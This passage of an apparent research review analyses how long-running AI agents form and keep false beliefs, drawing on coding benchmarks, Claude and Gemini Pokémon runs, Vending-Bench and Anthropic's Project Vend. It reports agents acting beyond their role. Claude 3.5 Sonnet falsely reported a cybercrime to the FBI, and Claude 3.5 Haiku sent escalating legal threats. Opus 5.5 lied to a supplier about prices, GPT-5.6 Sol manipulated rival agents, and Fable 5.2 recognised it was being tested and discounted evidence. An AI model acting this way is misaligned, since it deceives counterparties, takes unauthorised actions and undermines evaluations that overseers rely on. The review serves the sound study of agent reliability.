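Early coding agents often got stuck after a failed edit. In *SWE-agent* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo eventually made a successful edit in 90.5% of cases, but in only 57.2% after one failed attempt. Chains of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of its failures on one test set. The scaffold rejected edits that introduced syntax errors, which reduced the problem and raised the success rate from 15.0% to 18.0%.

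Such edit loops are now much less common. *RepoLaunch* (2026) reports that they account for under 4% of failures among newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tasks and scaffolds were also different, so the models alone may not explain the decline. Newer agents more often fail to find all the code they need to change. In *LoLBench* (2026), which tests 28 combinations of model and scaffold on large software systems, finding the right code was the largest source of failure, ahead of editing it.

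OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, has a more general safeguard that treats an agent as stuck after four identical pairs of action and observation in a row. This rule takes little compute and rarely interrupts useful work, but it would have missed the sudo run because the agent used three different commands to get the same reply four times. DeLoop's stricter rule would have flagged only step 4, two steps after the evidence had contradicted the diagnosis.

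A detector that counted repeated error messages instead of repeated commands would have caught the sudo run, but it would also interrupt a programmer who is making progress on a difficult bug while the same test keeps failing. To tell these cases apart, it would have to judge whether the attempts test different explanations for the error.

A turn limit stops an agent after a fixed number of steps, so it requires no judgement. In the setup that Bouzenia and Pradel studied, RepairAgent stops after 40 steps and OpenHands after 100. These limits keep a stuck run from continuing indefinitely, but they don't help the agent solve the task. Some newer agents also rarely reach them. In *RepoLaunch*, agents reached the 100-step limit in only about 5% of failures, so most had already stopped with a wrong or incomplete solution.

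Other scaffolds try to make the agent change its plan. The monitor in *Process-Centric Analysis* looks for long cycles, long periods in one phase of work and failed actions. It might then tell the agent that it seems stuck looking for the bug and should run tests. The monitor leaves the earlier steps in the history because the agent may need them. Warnings alone may not be enough for weak models, since Qwen3-8B in DeLoop kept proposing calls it had already made, even when a blocker refused them.

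*Think Locally, Explain Globally* goes further by having an ordinary program, rather than the language model, control the investigation. The program moves through a map of connected services and decides which one to examine next, and the model judges only the evidence about that service. When a judgement changes, the program passes the change to neighbouring services so that their explanations can be revised.

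The researchers compared this system with an ordinary ReAct agent on 35 incidents. They also gave the ReAct agent the same procedure as written instructions. The table shows recall based on a majority of three runs.

| Model | ReAct agent | ReAct agent with written procedure | Program in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 2.9% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 0.0% | 94.3% |

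The models could evidently judge the evidence when the program chose what to examine, but they could not reliably carry out the same investigation by following instructions. This shows how much a scaffold can compensate for poor planning and self-monitoring, but it doesn't show that the scaffold caused the original failures. The method depends on a map of how the services are connected, and many coding tasks have no comparable map.

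Even ordinary scaffolds can make a large difference. In Zhao and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 19% of tasks in the simplest scaffold, MiniSWE, and 40% in Terminus2. But misusing available information accounted for almost the same share of its failures in both, at 57% and 58%.

### Loops caused by the program's own code

In some agents, the scaffold itself creates the loop. For *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), Hou, Wang and colleagues searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling a model or tool without a firm limit. Their program traces how model calls, tool calls and retries lead back to one another, then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. It reported 74 suspected faults, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, across 47 projects.

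The LiteRAG project prompts a model for a plan and tries to convert the answer into a form the program can use. If the conversion fails, the program discards the error and prompts the model again, with no limit on the number of attempts. The model never receives the error, so even one that learns well from feedback could not use it to correct its answer.

An assistant published by NVIDIA has a loop that a capable model could escape more easily. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the program adds a message asking for a real output and tries again. The message gives the model a chance to correct itself, but if the model keeps returning nothing, the loop continues and the history grows with every attempt.

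The two most common patterns were unlimited retries (17 cases) and unlimited repeated tool calls (16). In another 14, several agents could keep talking to one another indefinitely. Hou and colleagues found all 68 cases by reading code, so these loops could run forever but may never have done so. The affected projects make up 0.7% of the sample, but the search may have missed others, and it did not cover agents that make no progress within a properly limited loop.

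Most popular frameworks offer a limit on turns or retries, but developers sometimes leave it out, disable it or put it in the wrong place. For example, a limit of ten turns on one agent does not stop the surrounding program from restarting that agent each time it reaches the limit.

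## Claude and Gemini playing Pokémon

Language models playing the video game Pokémon have run for tens or hundreds of thousands of steps, while most of the coding runs described so far ended within about 100. Since early 2025, developers have streamed such runs live, showing the model's reasoning next to the game, and viewers have recorded how wrong ideas arose and how long the models acted on them. These records are weaker evidence than an experiment, because most models played only once and the developers kept changing the scaffold. But the runs are long enough to show what happens when an agent writes a false belief into its own notes.

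### How Claude plays

In Pokémon Red, the player explores towns and caves, catches and trains creatures, and defeats eight gym leaders, who each award a badge. The player then crosses a cave called Victory Road and must win a final series of battles. In Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*, David Hershey, who developed Claude Plays Pokémon at Anthropic, says he wanted to see how the model handles very long tasks.

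At each step, the model receives a screenshot, writes out its reasoning and chooses one or a few button presses. It sees nothing more until the next screenshot, so if the character walks into a tree, the model has to infer that from the new image. Because the models read pixel art poorly, Hershey also gave Claude some information from the game's memory.

A full game produces far more text than fits in the context window, which was 200,000 tokens according to michaelyliu6's *Claude Plays Pokemon*. Claude therefore keeps notes that it can read, rewrite and delete. In the early versions, a second copy of Claude acted as a critic and helped maintain the notes. Old screenshots and reasoning eventually drop out of the context, so the notes are the agent's only detailed long-term record.

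### What makes the game a useful test

*So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) says that an average person finishes the game in 26 hours. Some readers objected that this figure probably reflects experienced players and leaves out people who gave up. People, like language models, can get stuck on something trivial. One reader recalled failing as a child to leave the first room, because the exit was a carpet where the player had to stand and press down.

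Pokémon is useful for studying long runs because early choices can matter much later. In Victory Road, for example, the player has to push boulders with a move called STRENGTH, which requires an item from a much earlier area. Claude Opus 4.5 left that item on the ground and had to go back for it. Losing a battle doesn't end the game, so an agent can stay stuck for weeks. Viewers also know the map, so they can tell when the agent has written something false.

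One disadvantage of Pokémon as a test is that the models have learned from the many online guides to it, so good play may come partly from memory.

### How a false belief led Claude to delete its notes

Mt. Moon is a cave with a few levels, which players reach early in the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 78 hours to get through it on its second public attempt. According to Bradshaw, it tried to talk to trainers it had already beaten, searched along solid walls for exits, and kept taking a short dead-end route instead of the longer correct one.

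That attempt ended after 35,000 steps because the agent didn't realise that it had to talk to a character called Bill. It walked in circles, entered the same buildings again and wrote that the game might be broken. Hershey's project then gave the model a better memory system, with separate files for short-term and long-term notes. On the third attempt, those files were of little use after the following sequence of events:

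1. After about 25 hours in Mt. Moon, all of the agent's Pokémon fainted. The game moved the character to a Pokémon Center, a place for healing, on the side of the cave where it had entered.
2. The model concluded that it had made it through the cave.
3. It deleted its notes on the routes through Mt. Moon, since it no longer seemed to need them.
4. It still had to cross the cave, now without those notes.

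Bradshaw writes that the agent lost a battle, while Engadget describes the fainting as a deliberate escape. Either way, the model correctly concluded that it had left the cave but misidentified which side it was on. The new memory system couldn't prevent this error, and it allowed the error to do much more damage.

Claude could correct a false belief quickly when the game contradicted it immediately. In an example from michaelyliu6, Claude stood in front of an ordinary house and described it as a Pokémon Center. Nothing happened when it tried to go in, and it recognised the mistake within a few steps. The conclusion about Mt. Moon was harder to correct because deleting the notes produced no error.

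A false belief can last much longer once an agent writes it in its notes. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, qingze describes an early test in which a small model noted that all movement directions failed. The model relied on this note for 1,800 or more turns, until qingze abandoned the run. A single successful step would have disproved the note, but an agent that believes it has little reason to try moving.

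The way the scaffold handled memory may have made this worse. In the version that qingze published, a summary replaces the screenshots and reasoning every 20 turns, while the notes go back into the prompt on every turn. A conclusion in the notes therefore stays in the prompt after the evidence for it is gone. qingze later added an instruction saying that notes are past guesses and that the model should test any claim that the game has frozen, but did not compare runs with and without it, so its effect is unknown.

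### A tree and a key that Opus 4.5 overlooked

The next four Claude models to play, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, reached the same points faster than 3.7 Sonnet but then got stuck in the same places. One was the gym of Erika, the fourth leader, where the player has to use a move called CUT to remove a small tree blocking the way.

Opus 4.5 spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, circling this gym. It knew the solution involved CUT, but tried to walk through walls and cut through the roof. It finally left to work on another part of the game, came back more than 13,000 steps later, and found the right tree almost immediately.

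At one point, the agent walked past the tree, which was visible on the screen, while looking for an open path. It noticed the tree a few minutes later on the way back, when it was no longer looking for a path. The model could evidently recognise the tree, so poor vision was not the whole problem. Its expectations also seem to have affected what it noticed.

The same thing happened in the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze with floor arrows that carry the player along. The goal was to the right, but the only way forward was via two arrows on the left. Opus 4.5 visited this spot dozens of times but seems to have noticed the arrows fewer than five times. It also mistook a grey wall for the elevator it was looking for.

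Opus 4.5 then needed just over 50,000 steps to get through Silph Co., an office building where the player has to find a key card. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) reports that the agent treated items on the ground as worthless, and the card was on the ground. It checked the same floors for weeks, and when it saw the card, it often dismissed it as an unimportant character. A belief like this is hard to correct, because an agent that never picks up items won't learn that one of them is valuable. Opus 4.5 eventually picked up the card for no apparent reason.

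Opus 4.5 spent another 112,000 steps in a mansion later in the game, where switches open some barriers and close others. It couldn't work out which switch did what, and it repeatedly wrote wrong conclusions in its notes. Silph Co. and the mansion together account for about 70% of the 230,000 steps it had taken by the time it was stuck in Victory Road with all eight badges.

### The record from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5

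| Model | Furthest point | Steps | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Three badges | About 35,000 | Game-memory text, navigation tool, notes and critic |
| Opus 4.5 | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road | 230,000 | Fewer tailored prompts; arrow mazes made easier |
| Opus 4.6 | Stuck in Victory Road | About 30,000 to get there | Changes not given |
| Opus 4.7 | Finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 | Not comparable | Zoom, stored screenshots and more button presses per step; no critic |
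| Fable 5 | Finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake | Not published | Screenshots without maps, navigation aids or game-memory text |

The three badges come from a test that Anthropic published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The public attempt that ended at Bill earned two badges. Earlier models did much worse. Futurism reports that Claude 3.5 stalled in the starting town, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) describes a run in which Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town after 14,000 steps.

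New scaffold features for Opus 4.5 labelled the arrows in mazes as obstacles and delayed screenshots until the character had stopped spinning. These changes made the Team Rocket Hideout easier than it had been for earlier models, so improvements in the model may not fully explain why Opus 4.5 got through it.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, compared with roughly 200,000 for Opus 4.5. A gap this large probably reflects a real improvement, but each figure comes from one run, and two obstacles account for most of the difference. Opus 4.5 would have arrived tens of thousands of steps sooner if it had picked up the key card on its first visit to the right floor.

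In Victory Road, Opus 4.6 had to push boulders onto floor switches. According to *A year late*, it couldn't see the switches. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every square it could reach, but this took too long in the later puzzles, and it was stuck there for months.

Opus 4.7 received tools for zooming in on parts of the screen and for storing screenshots. It could see the switches without zooming, so *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* attributes its success mainly to better vision. Other changes to the scaffold may also have helped. The model could now enter longer sequences of buttons, which reduced the number of steps. It could also press the same button several times in a menu, so running away from a battle used less of the context window. Some changes removed help, including the critic and hints about how to interpret the picture.

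Luck may have played a part too. Earlier models had used the move DIG to leave a cave when they were stuck, which resets the boulder puzzles. Opus 4.7 never had a Pokémon that knew DIG and eventually threw away the item that teaches it. One viewer considers this important, but another thinks DIG would only have delayed the agent, because its notes allowed it to solve the same puzzles again quickly.

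The Fable 5 run is better evidence that the models themselves improved, because the model had less help from its scaffold. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 had finished FireRed using only screenshots, whereas earlier Claude models had struggled with the game even with additional tools. Anthropic did not publish the number of steps or attempts.

qingze tested the claim with an independently built scaffold and a Chinese translation of FireRed. Fable 5 won the first badge in 1,785 turns. At turn 78, its notes already mentioned an item called Oak's Parcel, which did not appear in the game for another 141 turns. The prompt had told the model not to rely on what it knew about Pokémon.

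In a follow-up described in *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze gave Fable 5 a fan-made game called Team Rocket Edition. The game came out in January 2026, so the model is unlikely to have seen a guide to it in training. The scaffold and the 2,000-turn limit were unchanged.

| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge and part of Route 3 | Middle of the first mission |
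| Uses of "blocked" in the model's text | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

These figures suggest that knowing the game prevented many repeated mistakes, though the fan-made game's harder maps may also explain part of the difference. The model also wrote 80% more text while playing the fan-made game, so "blocked" was only about twice as frequent for the same amount of text. The small difference in repeated screens suggests that the agent was mostly wandering rather than stuck in a tight loop.

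The agent lost track of a place it had already found. At turn 456, it described a building in front of it as looking like a Pokémon Center and walked past. At turn 1,570, it received a task involving a cook at the Pokémon Center and wrote this down, but then went back to the base where it had started. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing in its notes where the Pokémon Center might be. It evidently had no usable record of the building's location.

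### False information in Gemini's context

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a sister version of Red, in May 2025, a year before Claude finished Red. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built Gemini's scaffold. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the run in detail.

Zhang's scaffold translated much of the screen into text, using data from the game's memory. It kept a map of every square the agent had seen and counted the visits to each. The agent could also call two specialised copies of Gemini, one to plan routes and one to solve boulder puzzles. Every 100 turns, the scaffold replaced the recent history with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries further. The model also kept a separate list of its current goals.

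One of Gemini's false beliefs evidently came from a different version of the game. In Pokémon Blue, the player gets past a thirsty guard by giving him a drink from a vending machine. In FireRed, the guard wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini several times concluded that it needed the TEA and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard. These failures did not reliably correct the mistake.

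The report calls a severe form of this problem "context poisoning". False information about the game gets into several parts of the context, such as the summary and the goals, and can take a very long time to remove. The agent may then pursue a goal that is impossible or no longer relevant. In one example, Gemini reasoned that entering and leaving a house might make a guard move.

The scaffold's structure helps explain why such errors last. Suppose Gemini writes at turn 90 that it needs the TEA. The summary at turn 100 may include this claim, and the model then reads it on every turn until the scaffold compresses the summaries at turn 1,000. If finding the TEA is also one of its goals, correcting the summary isn't enough, because the goal list still directs the agent to look for it. Each copy may also look like support for the others, although they all come from the same mistake.

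In Zhang's scaffold, another copy of Gemini read the context every 25 turns, criticised the agent's play and tried to point out false statements. But this critic read the same context as the agent, including any false information in it, and the report lists the critic as one source of the fixations. A critic that compared each claim with the current state of the game might have done better.

For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game. The agent avoided several of the earlier false beliefs, though the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge. Fable 5 partly ignored a similar instruction, so a prompt can probably reduce the influence of memorised facts but not remove it.

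As Gemini's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it also tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal, but it suggests that a long history can cause repetition as well as prevent it. Similarly, in the planted-error experiments, a record full of mistakes led to more mistakes.

Like Claude, Gemini had trouble where the goal looks close but the correct route is a detour, as in the arrow maze in the Team Rocket Hideout. But the copy of Gemini that planned routes solved such a maze on its first attempt when it was given the whole problem at once. Both used the same underlying model, so the difficulty must have come partly from the main agent working through the maze one short move at a time, with a long history in its context.

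Gemini could also abandon a failing approach. On a sloping road, it got stuck on a square it couldn't walk out of because the scaffold pressed buttons too slowly. It spent four hours on methods that didn't work, including the move DIG, before it used the move FLY to travel to another town. This trap does not exist in the normal game, so the model could not have learned the solution from a guide.

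### Problems with ranking the completion times

Gemini finished its first run in 813 hours and its second in 406.5. Both runs used the same game and nearly the same model, but the difference is still hard to interpret because the setup changed. Zhang was still building the scaffold during the first run, and he added the boulder tool after Gemini had solved two of the four puzzles in Victory Road and slowed down on the third and fourth. The second run had the finished scaffold from the start, a newer version of the model and an instruction to ignore earlier knowledge, any of which could have saved time.

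Comparisons between companies are even harder. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) notes that the public runs used different games, scaffolds and measures of success, and concludes that they can't show whether a good result came from the model or from the software around it.

Step counts can't be compared between runs that allow different numbers of button presses per step. Walking along a corridor of 15 squares takes 15 steps if each step allows one button press, but only three if each allows five. The step counts of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 aren't comparable for this reason, and one viewer suspects that Opus 4.7 would do worse if button presses were counted instead. The number of hours a run takes also depends on how fast the model runs and how much it writes before each move.

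The scaffolds also gave the two models different kinds of help. Bradshaw's *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) notes that Gemini had more detailed text labels and a text version of the map, while Claude arguably had the better tool for walking to a chosen square. Gemini's faster completion therefore doesn't show that it was better than Claude at noticing mistakes. Later Gemini runs finished the game with much less help. One in early 2026 used a scaffold roughly comparable to Claude's, although the agent could write its own programs to plan routes.

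Comparing models in the same scaffold is more informative than comparing them in different ones. In Zhang's scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Flash progressed much more slowly than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often failed to find even fairly simple paths. Karten and colleagues have since built a standard test in another game, Pokémon Emerald. Agents play up to the first gym, which takes an average person about 82 minutes, and are scored on progress and time. The test makes comparisons fairer, but such a short segment is less likely to reveal a false belief that lasts for weeks.

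### Vision, memory, persistence and trust in notes

Poor vision explains where some of the Claude runs stopped. Opus 4.7 saw the switches in Victory Road and finished the game. But when Zhang once removed all images from Gemini's context, the model played about as well from text alone. Gemini had reliable text about its surroundings and still looked for the TEA, so clear observations don't prevent long-lasting false beliefs.

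Even the trouble with switches may have been only partly visual. One viewer of the Opus 4.6 run reports that the model distinguished the switches from the rest of the floor but usually misidentified them as items or decorations. It once wrote a note on what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files.

That deletion, like the one in Mt. Moon, supports memory loss as an explanation, and so does the improvement in the models' notes. After 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had 31 files, including two nearly identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Opus 4.6 had three badges and 10 organised files, including one on lessons from its failures. Better notes may have caused some of Opus 4.6's progress in the game, though a more capable model would also play better for other reasons.

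Better memory storage alone seems to help only a little. In *Research Notes*, a researcher let Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 attach permanent labels to places on the map while playing Pokémon Red. The agent stopped forgetting where the Pokémon Center was, but the overall benefit was marginal. Memory loss also can't explain cases in which the agent accurately remembered a false claim.

Some viewers think the models lack anything like the boredom or frustration that would push a person to try something else. Opus 4.5 did find the tree soon after it returned from another task. But Opus 4.7, which changed plans more readily, often left dungeons it could have finished and lost time travelling. For example, it left a dark tunnel to get a move that lights it up, although the scaffold already marked the walkable squares. Switching more often helps only if the agent can judge which approaches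 have failed, which requires self-monitoring.

Gemini's reasoning sometimes resembled distress. When its Pokémon were weak, it repeatedly wrote that it had to heal them or escape at once. According to *Gemini 2.5*, its reasoning seemed to get worse at these times, and for long stretches it didn't use its route planner.

The agents' trust in their own notes best explains why some of the false beliefs lasted so long. It explains both the small model's reliance on its note about movement and Gemini's impossible goals, neither of which required poor vision or a missing record. It doesn't explain how the beliefs began, and the evidence is a few striking episodes. A developer could test this explanation by restarting an agent from the same saved game several times with the false note and several times without it.

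If the explanation is right, notes should include the evidence for a claim as well as the claim. One of Opus 4.6's notes recorded that a wall was solid, which positions along it the model had checked, and at which step. An agent that reads such a note can avoid testing the wall again, and if it later gets stuck, it can see which positions it hasn't tried.

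## A simulated vending business

Most of the models that played Pokémon did so only once, so we can't tell how often a false belief would have ruined their runs. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI agent testing company Andon Labs, repeated one long task several times with each of nine models. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to find suppliers, order stock, fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. None of these jobs is hard, but a run can cover months of simulated time.

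### How Vending-Bench works

The agent can search the web, read and write email, and check its bank balance and storage. A sub-agent does the physical work of stocking the machine, setting prices and emptying the cash box. The main agent sends it written instructions and can ask what it did. Each tool call moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. A separate tool skips to the next morning, when the agent learns what it has sold and whether it has new email. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from prices, the weather, the time of year, the day of the week and the variety of products.

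The model reads only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It can save information in a scratchpad and two databases, but it has to look that information up itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary in the scratchpad every day but never looked any of them up.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours. The score is the agent's net worth, counting its cash, the money still in the machine and its unsold stock valued at wholesale prices.

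This score doesn't always show that an agent has broken down, because one that gives up immediately loses only $2 per simulated day and can outscore one that trades badly for months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest result was $476, which is the starting $500 minus 12 days of fees. Four of the nine models averaged less than $476.

### How a late delivery led to a report to the FBI

Suppliers confirm each order with an expected arrival date. The goods may arrive late that day, while the agent starts work in the morning. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, a mistake about a delivery had the following consequences:

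1. The agent assumed that its order had arrived and told the sub-agent to stock the machine. The sub-agent reported errors, because the goods were not in storage yet.
2. The agent did not conclude that the delivery was late. It also wrongly believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, although the actual rule concerns unpaid fees.
3. At message 190, it searched for emergency contacts for a system failure. It then emailed an "executive team" to ask for help.
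4. At message 245, it announced that it was closing the business.
5. The simulation kept charging the daily fee. At message 311, the agent complained of unauthorized charges, and at message 359 it reported them to the FBI as a cybercrime.
6. When the scaffold told it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and that only the FBI could deal with the matter. Its last message, number 1,076, was empty.

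The assumption in step 1 was an ordinary wrong guess. It became part of a false belief when the agent blamed the errors on a system failure. The fee in step 5 was direct evidence that the business was still open, but the agent had already decided that it was closed, so it interpreted the fee as theft. The agent used each wrong conclusion to explain the next piece of evidence, so more evidence did not help. The agent could have recovered by waiting for the email that announces a delivery or by checking its storage again later.

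Backlund and Petersson found that most failures began with the same mistake about deliveries, though the models reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, at first giving 30 days' notice of legal action and eventually one second's. After 77 days of fees, it demanded $30,926.50, of which $272.50 was for the goods. Because the wording and demands kept changing, a count of exact repeats could miss that the model was repeating a failing approach.

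The worst run of o3-mini also began with a delivery that had not arrived. Later, the agent started writing that it was advancing to the next day without calling the tool, and it made no working call for about 1,300 messages. The scaffold kept replying "Continue on your mission by using your tools," which did not explain that the calls were in the wrong format, so the scaffold contributed to the failure. Each failed message also added another example for the model to copy.

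One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent recovered after a long delay. At message 245, it declared that its business had failed. At message 1,081, it reread an email and noticed that it was dated after the failed attempt to stock the machine. The agent inferred that the goods had since arrived, so it had the sub-agent stock them and made some sales. Its ability to use the evidence after reconsidering it fits weak self-monitoring better than an inability to learn within the task.

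### Best and worst runs

Backlund and Petersson list each model's average and worst results, which together set a minimum for its best run. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five results add up to about $11,090. Two runs made no gain, with one ending at $476 and the other at no more than $500. The other three must have averaged at least $3,371, so the best run ended with at least that much. The last column of the table gives this minimum for each model.

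| Model | Average net worth | Worst run | Best run, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | $3,371 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | $1,041 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | $633 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | $746 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | $883 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | $401 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | $383 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | $353 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | $274 |

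Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests that its row describes a single run. A person who tried the task once, with no prior knowledge of it, made $844.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best run earned at least seven times as much as its worst, with the same scaffold and instructions. In the best run, the agent tracked the average daily sales of each product and discovered that it sold more at weekends, which the human player did not notice. So the model could learn from its results within a task, but even in that run it sometimes ordered new products when it should have restocked the machine from storage.

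### Testing whether full memory caused the breakdowns

Language models often do worse as their input gets longer. If this caused the breakdowns, they should happen while the history is still growing toward its 30,000-token limit. Backlund and Petersson therefore compared the day each model stopped selling with the day its history reached that limit.

| Model | Sales stopped (average day) | Memory full (average day) |
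|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length cannot be the only reason for the breakdowns.

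The correlation is weak support for this conclusion because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which may have had only one run. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.81. Even a high correlation would not show that full memory causes breakdowns, because both columns count simulated days, and a model that does little each day will tend to reach both points later.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a 60,000-token memory did worse than those with 10,000 tokens, so running out of memory was evidently not the main problem for that model.

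Lost records could still have contributed to some of the breakdowns. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled and the scaffold had begun to drop old messages. In DeLoop, dropping or summarising old messages made loops more common. Lost records are a less likely explanation for the run that ended with the FBI. That agent was already looking for emergency contacts at message 190, and the whole run was much shorter than the 51 days that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took on average to fill its memory.

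### Newer models on Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and scores the agent only on its bank balance at the end. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent also has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original *Vending-Bench*. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the scaffold trims the context automatically at 69,000 tokens. Because of these changes, scores from the two versions are not comparable.

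By late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok 4.7, compared with $35 for the earlier Grok 4.3. Newer models do not always earn more, as Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, about $2,000 less than Opus 5.

The leaderboard provides indirect evidence that early collapses have become rare among the best models. An agent that did nothing would now run out of money on day 250, so a run that collapsed early would probably end near zero. If one of a model's five runs ended that way, the standard deviation of its results would be at least 50% of the average and the standard error at least 22%. Andon Labs gives a margin below 19% for each of the top ten models. If these margins are standard deviations or standard errors, none of the ten had a run that ended with almost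 nothing.

An agent that stopped trading in the tenth month would keep most of its earnings, so a late collapse might not show in the balances. But Andon Labs also reports that the top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the original test every model's tool use fell over time.

The published logs are less helpful on this point. Those that Andon Labs quoted in September 2026 show agents deceiving suppliers rather than collapsing after a missed delivery, but the company chose them to illustrate misconduct. According to an account of a talk by Petersson (AI Engineer, 2026), the team began to focus more on how agents made money and less on how much they made after testing Opus 4.6. Collapses could therefore go unmentioned.

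Smaller factual errors are still common. Andon Labs says models "misremember prices all the time", so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up.

An agent can earn a higher balance without correcting such errors, and a false statement can even raise its profits. In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. Opus 5.5 was lying, but an agent that misremembered the price could have won the same discount, and nothing would have prompted it to correct its mistake. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test of vending agents, similarly notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

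Individual episodes are better evidence of whether agents correct their beliefs. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a version of the test in which several models compete at the same location. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day, Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and also lowered its price to $2.14. By contrast, in one of the 2025 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed its poor sales on the location and began looking for permits for another site, when in fact it had not worked out how to stock the machine.

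An agent that correctly believes it is in a test can also discount useful evidence, because if it treats every setback as part of the test, it has less reason to ask whether its own decisions caused it. Claude Fable 5.2 realised that it was in a test and remembered details of the original Vending-Bench paper, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). It interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as test questions. It was partly right, because the test includes such events by design. But it placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and finished 12th.

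### A repeated mistake in Anthropic's real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic had a modified version of Claude, called Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's review of the first phase, an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers worked at Anthropic. Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may have lost the record of its decision, or remembered the decision but given in to the next customer who asked.

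Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company gave Claudius software for customer records, better inventory tools and a second agent to act as chief executive. AllMind AI's *Project Vend* reports that Anthropic also replaced the original model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Weekly losses became rare, but because Anthropic changed both the model and the scaffold, it is unclear from the profits which change helped more. Better records could keep Claudius from forgetting its decisions, but customers might still talk it out of them. The Decoder reports that the agent was still open to manipulation in the second phase.

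## Science agents that gather evidence and do not use it

Researchers can more easily check whether an agent changed its mind when it should have in a scientific task, where it proposes an explanation, tests it and gets a result that fits or doesn't. When a vending agent's plan fails, it is often unclear which of its beliefs was wrong. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, 2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains. They found unused evidence in most of the runs they labelled, and concluded that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the problem. However, their counting method probably exaggerates the problem, and a newer system has greatly improved agents' results by changing only the scaffold.

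### The tasks and the labels

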